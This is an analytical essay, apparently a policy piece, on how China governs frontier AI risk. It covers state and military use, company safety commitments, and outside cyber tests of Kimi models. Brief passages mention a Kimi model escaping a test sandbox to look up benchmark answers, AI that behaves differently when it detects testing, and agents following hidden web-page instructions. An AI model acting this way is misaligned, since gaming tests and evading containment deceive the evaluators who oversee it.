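According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. He seems to be right about outlets of that standing. Version 3.0 of the Framework had already mentioned human survival in September, and it describes models resisting control in far more detail, but it came from TC260, a technical committee, while *Qiushi* is written for officials in every branch of the Party.

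The sceptical view is that this is the journal's own opinion, not a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't ask for a slowdown. Sceptics can also argue that the warning helps China promote a global institution that it hosts. Right after the warning, Qing Yuan concludes that such risks cross borders and that no country can handle them alone, and the essay later promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai. The timing fits this reading too, because Xi was due to meet the American president, Donald Trump, three days after the essay appeared.

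Diplomatic motives explain the essay's topic better than they explain its inclusion of the sentence. The essay could have argued for cooperation by citing deepfakes and attacks on power grids, which are easier to prove. A diplomatic text would also work better in a speech to foreigners than in a Chinese journal for Party members. However, *Qiushi*'s editors know that foreign analysts read it closely.

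Much of the disagreement is about how likely a state with no special concern about frontier risk would be to publish such a sentence. The starting point used earlier was a 25% probability that China is worried. If a worried state would have had a 40% chance of publishing the sentence by now and an unconcerned state only a 10% chance (these numbers are again made up), the essay raises that probability to 57%. If diplomacy alone would have given an unconcerned state a 30% chance, the probability rises only to 31%.

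The lower end looks more reasonable. The Framework already contained similar ideas, and specialists who had drafted or read it could easily have passed them to *Qiushi*, so the essay is not fully independent evidence. The recommendations also don't require China to give anything up. A Central Committee text or a speech by Xi that repeated the point about AI developing its own goals would move the estimate much further, but none seems to have appeared so far. On 1 December the People's Daily article *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026) returned to Xi's July formula and presented "safe and controllable" as an important precondition for AI's own high-quality development, which is a very different concern from human survival.

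Chinese AI companies did not treat the *Qiushi* warning as a Party order to stop. The roundup by jacquesthibs reports that the developer Zhipu is aiming for a next model that is "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies increasingly expect AI to match people, but don't yet expect it to far surpass them. If so, many of these companies would find the warning remote even if they took the journal seriously.

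### Xi, Trump and "joint guardrails"

The two governments had started talking about these risks before the essay came out. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, they agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The next exchange was due by November.

The dialogue's name can mislead, because "super intelligence" was Trump's chosen term for AI. Some headlines said Xi had agreed to it, but China's foreign ministry was more careful, saying that China attached importance to the American position and "respects the U.S. formulation", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). This polite response to a choice of words is no evidence that Beijing expects machines to surpass people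 soon.

An incident channel could be more valuable than any of the essays, because using it would mean telling a rival about an embarrassing failure, but that depends on whether either side ever reports one. Trump did not sound cooperative on 26 September, when he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he would "rather not integrate" with China because America was well ahead, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

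Eight weeks later, Trump's tone had changed. He met Xi on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen and said the next day that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary added that both sides wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, as jacquesthibs notes.

So the evidence that China agreed to "joint guardrails" comes from the American side. Xi had been calling for international cooperation on AI since 2023 and had little reason to refuse, so he would probably have agreed whether or not he fears losing control of AI. Trump's position changed more than Xi's did. Outsiders would learn far more about Xi's priorities from a published text that specified the guardrails and the laboratories they covered.

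## Rules for the state's own use of AI: agencies, police and the military

Almost every rule described so far is meant for companies that serve the public, but the Chinese state also uses a lot of AI. *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age*, by the state-run think tank CAICT, lists more than 50 large models that provincial and local governments had deployed. CSET, which translated the report, notes that many of these governments want to detect and suppress unrest early, and infers that they are using the models to strengthen surveillance.

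State users of AI can create frontier risks, as companies can. In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that a hacking group had used its Claude model to carry out most of a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. Anthropic was confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group; Beijing regularly denies carrying out such attacks. A state laboratory could also lose control of an AI agent, as a private one could.

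### The guidelines for government offices

The most detailed public text on civilian agencies' use of AI is the *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and the National Development and Reform Commission issued on 10 October 2025. It is guidance that offers government departments at every level a "work orientation and basic reference", and it contains no penalties.

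The guidelines suggest thirteen ways for offices to use models, including answering the public's questions, pre-filling forms, drafting documents, predicting market risks and simulating emergency plans. More intrusive uses include analysing camera and drone footage for "anomalous behavior" and helping law enforcement staff find leads in case data.

For common tasks such as drafting and answering questions, agencies should use only market-tested models that have completed the CAC's registration procedure (备案). This is stricter than the Interim Measures, which don't cover internal use. It also gives companies a commercial reason to register their models, since they can't easily sell unregistered ones to government offices. But the published tests for registration don't cover loss of control or help with weapons, so a registered model may never have been tested on either. For specialised tasks,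 such as supporting law enforcement, agencies may train their own models, and the passage that allows this doesn't require them to register those models.

Most of the safeguards concern leaks, errors and attacks on the system:

| Danger | What agencies should do |
|---|---|
| Leaked secrets | Keep secrets out of unclassified models; install "guardrails"; guard against leaks when sensitive data is combined |
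| Wrong answers | Have people review output, or compare several models; display a risk warning |
| Illegal or politically sensitive content | Filter input and output; decide which questions the model should refuse; let news organisations help vet training data |
| Attacks on the model | Detect hidden instructions and attempts to exhaust its computing power; keep and audit logs |
| Waste | Share models between offices; don't build systems for show |
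| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Nothing specific |
| A model that evades human control | Nothing specific |

Before launching a system, agencies should test the model's algorithms, output, functions, settings, connected data and vulnerabilities. An agency could run all these tests thoroughly without finding out whether the model can break into another organisation's network.

This gap can reasonably be defended for small local offices, but less so for central ministries and provinces, which may deploy large models centrally and supply them to the offices below. A county tax office that uses an ordinary commercial chatbot to draft letters adds little to frontier risk, and it has no specialists who could test for dangerous capabilities. The developer is much better placed to do that. But this defence depends on somebody testing the developer's model, which no published Chinese rule specifically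 requires for these risks.

The guidelines come closest to addressing human control when they tell departments to keep large models in a "supportive" (辅助型) role. For example, a model could recommend how to respond to a gas leak, but an official would make the decision. This instruction probably reflects concern about responsibility and bad advice more than about machines resisting control, but it would help with both.

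Centralisation could also make the government's AI easier to supervise. Counties should in principle use the models and computing power of the government above them, and provinces should keep a single record of the models, datasets and computing resources on their government networks. The stated aims are to reduce waste and fragmented security, but a government would also need such a record before it could supervise its own most capable systems.

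### Secrecy rules

The guidelines leave AI in classified systems to the national secrecy authority, and say only that its use should advance "steadily" and according to that authority's requirements. The Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, requires a classified information system to pass an inspection before use, a check that most unreleased commercial models don't get.

The inspection is meant to stop secrets from getting out. Outsiders don't know whether inspectors also check what an AI model inside the system can do. Some of the precautions would help with both, because cutting a network off from the internet makes it harder for a spy to remove files and for an AI agent to reach outside computers. But an isolated network doesn't stop the people who run the model from misusing it.

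### What the Framework tells agencies

TC260's Framework treats government departments as both users and supervisors of AI. The main risk version 1.0 identifies in their use of AI is that staff may paste internal data into an AI service.

The same version gives broader advice to users in key areas, including government departments. They should assess an AI system's long-term effects before adopting it, audit it regularly and avoid relying on it completely for decisions. They should also record when staff overrule it, and be able to switch quickly to people or older systems after an accident. Being able to switch quickly would also help if a system got out of control, but the advice doesn't tell agencies to find out beforehand whether a system might resist being switched off.

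Another TC260 proposal in version 1.0, "end-use management", could go further by setting requirements for particular users and situations. A regulator could use these to restrict which state bodies may run very capable models. TC260 proposes them to prevent abuse of AI systems but names no agency, so officials could equally apply them to private buyers.

By version 3.0, the state's main role was to supervise others. According to 央广网, government departments are to concentrate on rules, standards, monitoring and assessment, while companies build safety into every stage from design to retirement. This division works less well when a ministry trains or runs a model itself, because the supervisor and the user may then be the same organisation. The principles in version 3.0 do not mention or exempt the police and armed forces. This makes little practical difference because the document is only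 advisory.

### Agents in state offices

The October 2025 guidelines encourage agencies to explore AI agents. *政务智能体发展研究报告* (a report on government agents), published by CAICT and Peking University in December 2025, says that these agents are moving from trials to large-scale use. It defines a government agent as a system that can perceive its surroundings, make decisions independently, call on tools and carry out tasks. That definition is hard to reconcile with a purely "supportive" role. An agency could keep the agent in that role by having a person approve each important step, but the more steps the agent takes, the less attention each approval is likely to get.

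Officials have also shown that they can restrict agents quickly. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that the authorities had moved to stop state-owned companies and government agencies from running OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, on office computers. China's computer emergency response centre warned that month that the tool could follow instructions hidden in web pages, misinterpret a user's request and delete important data, or load malicious plug-ins. An agent that deletes the wrong emails is acting against its operator's wishes, though the harm is far smaller than a threat to humanity.

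This episode is better evidence of official caution than the guidelines, because the state gave up a tool its own staff wanted to use. But it is weak evidence of concern about frontier risk, since an organisation worried only about leaks would have done the same.

TC260 followed with security guidelines for AI agents on 1 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026), they are for organisations that deploy or use agents based on large models. On an ordinary reading, that includes government offices as well as software companies.

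### Police and intelligence agencies

China's data laws cover the police, but with exceptions for much of their work. The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 applies to state bodies and limits their handling of personal information to what their legal duties require. They don't need a person's consent when they act within those duties, and they don't have to inform the person if doing so would interfere with them.

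Penalties are also lighter for state bodies. A company that seriously breaks this law can be fined up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its annual turnover. When a state body breaks it, its superior or the regulator orders it to correct the violation, and the officials responsible face disciplinary action.

Article 35 of the Data Security Law, also from 2021, allows the police and state security agencies to obtain data to protect national security or investigate crimes after going through "strict approval procedures". Organisations and individuals must cooperate. The law doesn't describe the procedures, so internal approval could be difficult for an officer to get or just a formality.

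The facial recognition measures that the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued in March 2025 follow a similar pattern. They allow face recognition equipment in public places if public safety requires it and visible signs are posted. Most police cameras serve that purpose. The measures also do not apply to processing faces for research and algorithm training, much as the Interim Measures do not apply to research on generative AI.

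These exceptions matter a great deal for privacy and political freedom, but they don't exempt the state from frontier safety rules, because these laws contain none. The Personal Information Protection Law, for example, doesn't require a company with a very capable model to test whether the model could help someone make weapons.

The more relevant case is an intelligence agency that wants a model to find software flaws. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described such models as a grave danger to China's infrastructure when foreigners have them. No public Chinese text limits his own ministry's use of them. This isn't surprising, since intelligence agencies elsewhere don't publish their rules on hacking tools in full either. Without a public rule, outsiders can't check the ministry's conduct, but the lack of one is little evidence about whether the ministry has internal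 controls.

The evidence is a little better for ordinary policing, because civilian regulators could have written limits on predictive software or live face recognition into public rules without revealing an operation. The EU's AI Act lets police use live face recognition in public only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or stopping a terrorist attack, and normally requires advance approval from a court or an independent authority. China's more permissive approach suggests that its leaders value police freedom to use AI more than outside control of it. A government could hold that view about surveillance and still worry about machines that resist shutdown.

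### The clauses that leave out the military

Two laws hand military matters to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs:

- The Cybersecurity Law leaves the Commission to make separate provisions for the security of military networks.
- The Data Security Law leaves it to draw up separate measures for military data, "on the basis of this Law".

The last phrase is a small difference, but it means the Commission's data rules should at least follow the general law's principles. The clause on networks has no such wording.

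The Interim Measures don't need a military clause, because they cover services to the public and an army's internal system isn't one. The next military exclusion could appear in the proposed AI law, but no official draft is public. Chinese scholars have published their own drafts, but a military clause in one of those would show what academics expect, not what the government plans.

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. It leaves defence to national governments, as China leaves it to the Central Military Commission. A military exclusion in a civilian law is therefore almost no evidence that a government doesn't care whether its weapons work properly.

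A better test is whether the military publishes its own rules. The US Defense Department has a public directive on autonomous weapons, last updated in January 2023, that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and senior review of certain weapons before development and again before use. China's armed forces don't seem to have published an equivalent.

The military has internal rules that could apply to some AI systems. In early 2022 state media announced that Xi had signed new regulations on testing military equipment. Their summary of the regulations described a series of tests, from technical performance to trials in combat conditions and checks after the equipment enters service. An autonomous drone would presumably have to pass them. Only a summary is public, so outsiders can't tell what happens when the equipment is an AI system that behaves differently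 when it detects that it is being tested.

Chinese military specialists worry about unreliable AI. Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for a 2024 study and found concerns about poor data, vulnerable networks and systems that commanders couldn't trust or understand. Commanders have a practical reason to care about reliability, since they need weapons that follow orders. That reason applies much less to a model that follows their orders perfectly and helps design a pathogen or attack a power grid.

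### What China says about military AI abroad

China's diplomatic statements have been fairly consistent. In December 2021 it submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN conference on conventional weapons, asking countries, especially the major powers, not to use AI to seek absolute military advantage. It also asked them to assess the technology's safety, keep weapon systems under human control and make sure people can stop them at any time.

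The last request is more useful than a general call for "controllable" AI because an engineer could test it. But the paper was a diplomatic submission about what countries should do, and it didn't say which Chinese weapons met the standard or who had checked.

China's definition of an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon is also narrow. Its 2022 paper for UN talks lists five features: the weapon is lethal, it works without human control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it starts, it kills indiscriminately, and it can learn and expand its abilities beyond what humans expect. The last feature is about loss of control. Critics read the list as requiring all five features. On that reading, a ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want to build, and a weapon with an off switch would be exempt.

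China endorsed a general call for responsible military AI at a conference in The Hague in February 2023. In September 2024 it declined to endorse a more detailed text in Seoul, which included human control over decisions on nuclear weapons. But two months later, after Xi Jinping met President Joe Biden in Lima, the White House said both leaders had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the official Chinese summary contained a similar statement.

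That statement is the strongest of the group because both governments put it on record and it concerns a specific decision. It is still narrow, and neither government described a way to check compliance. Both would still be keeping their word if a human made the final decision on the advice of an AI system that had misread a radar signal.

The Chinese defence ministry repeated the broader position on 24 September 2026. A spokesman, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, said that people must lead in military uses of AI and that weapon systems must always stay under human control, according to Sina Finance's *国防部：人工智能军事应用应当坚持以人主导* (2026). The statement is useful because the ministry speaks for the armed forces. But Jiang was answering a question about reports that American forces were using AI widely in their operations, so he was also criticising a rival.

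Then came Xi's meeting with Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, has the treasury secretary's exact words from the next day. Scott Bessent used "SI", for "super intelligence", and described the agreement in two ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
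- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These promises are quite different. Suppose a general approves an attack and sends a hundred drones, which then choose their own targets. This would satisfy the second promise, because a human was involved in launching the operation. The first would also require a human to be involved in choosing each target.

China's account, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), mentions neither version. In it, Xi says one sentence about AI, after trade, drugs, illegal migration and telecom fraud. The sentence, which doesn't mention the armed forces, calls for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control.

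Bessent may have been describing a private exchange that China left out of its summary, or he may have read a military meaning into Xi's general sentence. China had no obvious reason to refuse such an agreement, since its defence ministry had said much the same in September. But it did publish the nuclear point in 2024, so this time it either chose to leave out a military agreement or had less to report. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

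| Statement | Who recorded it | What humans are to control |
|---|---|---|
| UN position paper, December 2021 | China | Weapon systems, with the ability to stop them |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Both governments | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Defence ministry, September 2026 | China | Military uses of AI, and weapon systems |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | United States | Military decisions, or the launch of major operations |
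| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | China | AI in general |

The statements address the frontier risk of weapons acting on their own, but not the risk of people deliberately using AI to cause severe harm. An army that followed them could still use a fully obedient model for a devastating cyberattack, because a human would be in charge. Qing Yuan's essay in *Qiushi* raises a related concern, that existing law leaves gaps over who is guilty of a war crime when an autonomous weapon is involved.

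### A copied model in a state institute

A hypothetical case shows how the rules fit together. A research institute under a civilian ministry obtains the weights of an American company's most capable model without permission. The institute runs the model on its own servers, where forty researchers use it as an agent to find software flaws and help train Chinese models. Nobody outside the institute has access.

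In a milder, real case, Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Llama, a model from the American company Meta, for military intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the researchers could download the model because Meta had published its weights. The hypothetical case is more dangerous because the copied model is a frontier model that its developer never meant to release.

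| Rule | Does it apply? | Who would check? | What outsiders can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | No, while there is no service to the public | Nobody | Whether the CAC has asked about the model informally |
| Algorithm filing and generative AI registration | No, for the same reason | Nobody | As above |
| Government deployment guidelines | Probably not, unless a government department uses the model | The department and its superiors | Any stricter instructions from the ministry |
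| TC260's Framework | Only as advice | Nobody | Whether the institute follows it |
| Science ethics review | Probably, if the work counts as ethically sensitive | The institute's own committee, perhaps outside experts | Whether the committee met and what it decided |
| Cybersecurity and data security laws | Yes, for the network and data | The CAC, the police or the parent ministry | Inspection results |
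| Cyber incident reporting rules | Yes, after a serious incident | The ministry's cyber office, then the CAC | Most reports |
| State secrets law | Yes, if the project is classified | The secrecy authority | Nearly everything |
| Trade secret and criminal law | Yes, to the copying itself | Courts and police | Whether an official ordered it |

The Interim Measures require foundation models to come from lawful sources, but in AGORA's translation this rule binds only "providers", and the institute isn't one while it keeps the model to itself. If it put a chatbot based on the model online, it would have to show officials that the model came from a lawful source and submit to a security assessment. The institute could therefore avoid both requirements by keeping its most dangerous system secret.

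If the parent ministry's own staff started using the model to draft documents, the October 2025 guidelines would become relevant, because departments should use only registered models for general tasks such as drafting. An official who noticed could object, though the guidelines contain no penalty. If the ministry instead used the model for specialised law enforcement work, it could argue that the guidelines allow custom models, but it would still struggle to reconcile this with the instruction to use lawful foundation models when it provides AI services.

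Other laws apply to the theft whether or not the public sees the model. Chinese law protects trade secrets and punishes people who break into computer systems to take data. If the American company found out, it could complain to the police or sue in a Chinese court. A case would be much harder to win if the institute had acted on a security agency's orders, and the evidence might be a state secret.

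Ethics review comes closest to assessing the danger itself. An agent that finds software flaws might count as a highly autonomous system in a setting with risks to *anquan*, which would bring in outside experts. The institute could argue that its agent only assists researchers. That argument would probably go first to the institute's own committee, whose members work for the institute or were chosen by it.

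None of these rules clearly requires anyone to find out whether the model can mount a major cyberattack or would try to leave the institute's servers. Both questions are more urgent because the institute has its own copy, which the developer can't monitor. The institute could also remove the model's safeguards, as with a downloaded open model.

If the agent escaped and damaged the institute's systems, the institute would have to report it. Under CAC rules in force since November 2025, bodies attached to central government ministries must tell their ministry's cyber office of a serious network incident within two hours, and the most serious cases then go to the CAC. This is one of the few duties in the example that explicitly binds a state user and sets a deadline. It applies only after the damage has occurred, and classified systems may have a separate procedure.

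The ministry might also have strict rules that no outsider has seen. Those rules could require two people to approve every run, the servers to stay offline and specialists to test the model each month. Or the ministry could have told the institute to work as fast as possible. The public documents would look the same in both cases, so we can't use them to judge which is more likely.

Moving the institute into the armed forces would make it even harder to follow. The Central Military Commission's rules on networks and data would replace the civilian ones, and any ethics or equipment review would happen inside the military. If the agent attacked a company abroad, the obvious way to warn the other side would be the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September. But using it could mean admitting that the institute had copied the model.

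## Whether Chinese developers do what the documents ask

Chinese AI companies are much easier to observe than the Chinese state. Many release models that anyone can download and test, and they describe those models to foreign customers. Their conduct is only a partial check on the documents, though, because the documents mostly offer advice on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which companies can ignore without breaking any rule.

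### What the companies promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed AI Safety Commitments, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu (now called Z.ai abroad). The text came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose secretariat is at the state-run think tank CAICT, so the government had at least a close connection to the project.

The signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models (including by red teaming), protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and research frontier safety. The red-teaming promise goes further than the registration tests. But there is no penalty for breaking the commitments, and they don't require a company to set a level of danger at which it would hold a model back.

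Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was one of sixteen companies from around the world that accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Each agreed to set thresholds for severe risk, explain what it would do if a model came near them, and publish the result by February 2025. In June 2026 Z.ai still had no published framework, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. Alibaba and DeepSeek had none either. Neither did the French company Mistral, which had also signed in Seoul, so Chinese companies are not the only ones to have broken this promise. The index's reviewers gave a little credit for signing such commitments, though one reviewer called the commitments "generic and used only as a reference".

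The China AI Safety and Development Association, the research network launched in February 2025, has members with the expertise to check these promises, including Tsinghua University, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. But it has little staff of its own and no power to make a company hand over a model, and it doesn't seem to have published a test of one. A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper on the association's launch judged that its main job, at least at first, was to represent China in international discussions. Some of the most detailed public tests of Chinese models in 2026 came from London and Washington.

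### The Shanghai framework

Chinese researchers have written the kind of framework that the companies lack. Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that also trains its own models, released their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It describes how a developer can identify risks, set thresholds, test its models, and put safeguards and oversight in place. The risks it covers include misuse, loss of control, accidents and wider effects on society.

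The framework has two kinds of threshold, a "yellow line" that gives early warning and a "red line" that marks a danger nobody should accept. Developers may release a model below the yellow line with routine monitoring. A model between the two lines needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses the red line, developers should suspend its development or deployment. TC260's Framework has no instruction as definite as this last one.

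A companion report applied the method to recent Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, but none did for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. The researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

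Results like these go out of date quickly. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, notes that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on one demanding cyber benchmark at the end of 2025, and that the leading closed models have since begun to solve parts of it. The 2025 report is better evidence that serious people in Shanghai worry about frontier risk and know how to test for it than that Chinese models are safe now. The report doesn't bind any company, and nearly a year after its release, three of the best-known Chinese developers had published no framework of their own.

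### What leading developers publish

For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. They read evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly public documents, along with answers to a 35-question survey. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to return the survey. The experts graded the domains they knew best and chose their own weights for the indicators. They also received a summary of Chinese regulation so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies purely by Western disclosure practices. One of the experts, Yi Zeng, heads the Beijing Institute for AI Safety and Governance.

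| Domain | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic (US) | xAI (US) | Mistral (France) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ | D- | F |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- | D | F |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B | F | F |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ | D | D- |
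| Overall | D- | D- | F | C+ | F | F |

Each of the three Chinese companies got its best or joint-best grade for current harms, which draws heavily on standard safety benchmarks. All three failed risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities, and existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very capable AI under control. Chinese regulators check whether a chatbot's answers are acceptable but don't require those tests or plans, so the grades are roughly what one would expect from companies that do what regulators check. But Mistral, which operates under very different laws, also failed both domains, and no company scored above a D+ for existential safety.

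The index did find some good practice. Alibaba disclosed more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and the reviewers thought it had properly handled an incident in which an agent acted without permission. Z.ai had taken some precautions against the dangers of models used inside the company, which is an exception to the rest of the record because the Interim Measures don't apply to such models.

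An F can mean that a company runs no tests or that it doesn't publish the results, and the institute admits it has trouble telling which. The distinction matters more in China because companies there submit their assessments to the CAC and have no duty to publish them.

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 of them, and it found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813.

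The 3.6% figure probably overstates the problem. The 857 releases must include many small models and minor variants, and some date from before ChatGPT, when few developers in any country published such tests. A fairer count would compare each company's strongest recent model with American and European ones. It is more worrying that only nine releases in the same review had a result available at or before launch. Testing an open-weight model after its release can't change much, since people already have their copies.

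### What outside testers found

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3 by having it write exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and attack a simulated company network. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack, and the most cyber-capable American models reached 28.5. K3 did better than Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on the same preliminary tests.

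K3 scored lower than the American models because it was less capable, not more cautious. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. Chinese officials questioned models from Moonshot and other companies on politically sensitive topics in 2024, but no published rule required anyone to check whether Moonshot's models would help break into a network.

Irregular's tests support the same conclusion. K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches more reliably than GLM-5.2, although some of its work on finding flaws never led to a confirmed break-in.

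China's lag behind the American leaders also gives little protection. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British institute put the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. If that continues, freely downloadable models will be able to do as much to a network by the middle of next year as the best closed models can this winter.

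### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot took more care with K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It announced the model on 24 October 2026, Beijing time, and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) gives the fullest outside account of what Moonshot did about hacking.

Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as training went on, although nobody had tried to teach it to hack. The company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both when training the version it meant to release, but kept the general coding tasks.

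It then measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, with the software's defences switched on. It has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds Moonshot's figures for two other open models:

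| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. It would make little difference to an attacker. For example, if a target had two unrelated flaws of this kind and exploiting either one was enough to break in, the unfiltered model would succeed about 99% of the time and the released one about 96%.

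Removing training data is harder to undo than teaching a model to refuse. People who download the weights can train refusals away with fairly little computing power, but they need suitable data and more computing power to restore a skill the model never learned. This advantage applies only if the model lacks the skill, and K3.1 Pro still has most of it.

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It did not promise to make the model harmless. By its own figures, Moonshot met this aim, because the released version scores slightly below DeepSeek's open model, which the unfiltered version would have beaten. Moonshot also says that K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open models help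 defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review.

Defenders do benefit. But under Moonshot's principle, each company may go as far as others have already gone, so the level considered acceptable for an open model rises as closed models improve.

### Whether any rule required it

No published Chinese rule seems to have required Moonshot to remove anything. The Interim Measures don't mention hacking skills, and the registration tests don't measure them. The closest official text is the Framework's voluntary advice to keep weapons data out of training. Moonshot did the same with hacking material, which that advice doesn't cover. The accounts of the launch don't mention Moonshot removing weapons data.

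On 16 October, about a week before the launch, the commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of China's list of export-controlled technologies. It would ban the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malware, and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws. AsiaOne reports that the draft cites the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) says that companies must register specified exports in advance until the list is final.

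An open-weight release appears to count as an export. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster explained that foreigners may keep using Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but that transfers of the underlying technology fall under the export controls (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). The account also announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. It added that companies could continue with their commercial plans "as usual" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*).

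The draft probably came too late to cause Moonshot's decision. Moonshot had to decide to remove data from two stages of training before that training started, which for a model of this size would have been weeks or months earlier. Officials may have warned companies privately, or Moonshot may have guessed what was coming. In August, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) had argued that Beijing wanted both open models and control and had not yet decided how to balance them. A company aware of that debate had a reason to show that it could restrain itself. The draft better explains why Moonshot described the removal so fully in public.

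If the ministries adopt the controls, China will have a binding rule on at least one dangerous cyber capability. It would be an odd safety rule, though, because it would cover exports of a model but not its use by a hacker in China.

### Regulation, business and belief

Regulation explains very well how Chinese companies handle political content, since officials can hold up a launch over it. It also explains much of their silence on frontier risk. The index's reviewers thought that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected the Chinese regulatory environment, and said that leaving existential safety entirely to government guidance was "complete passivity". American companies respond to law in a similar way. Several published or expanded their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Chinese developers would probably start publishing weapons and cyber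 tests quickly if Beijing required it.

Commercial interest can encourage or discourage safety work. Testing takes money and skilled staff that smaller companies would rather use to build a better model, which may explain the ranking better than nationality does. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Krishan (2026) that the top three companies might be good at safety because they are American, or because they are the richest and have worked on it the longest, but he declined to guess which. xAI and Mistral received failing grades and are not Chinese, so it is hard to attribute poor grades to being Chinese alone.

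Restraint seemed to serve Moonshot's commercial interests. K3 had drawn scrutiny in August when it escaped a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers. The White House had accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips and training K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Moonshot also had a large market to protect, because American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, according to a report by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The removal seems to have reduced ordinary performance only slightly. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

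The beliefs of researchers are the hardest of these to observe. The Shanghai framework is good evidence of them, since neither a rule nor a customer required it. Moonshot's announcement is more ambiguous. A company interested only in its image could have said it had filtered the data without mentioning the awkward 81%, but a high hacking score also advertises a strong model.

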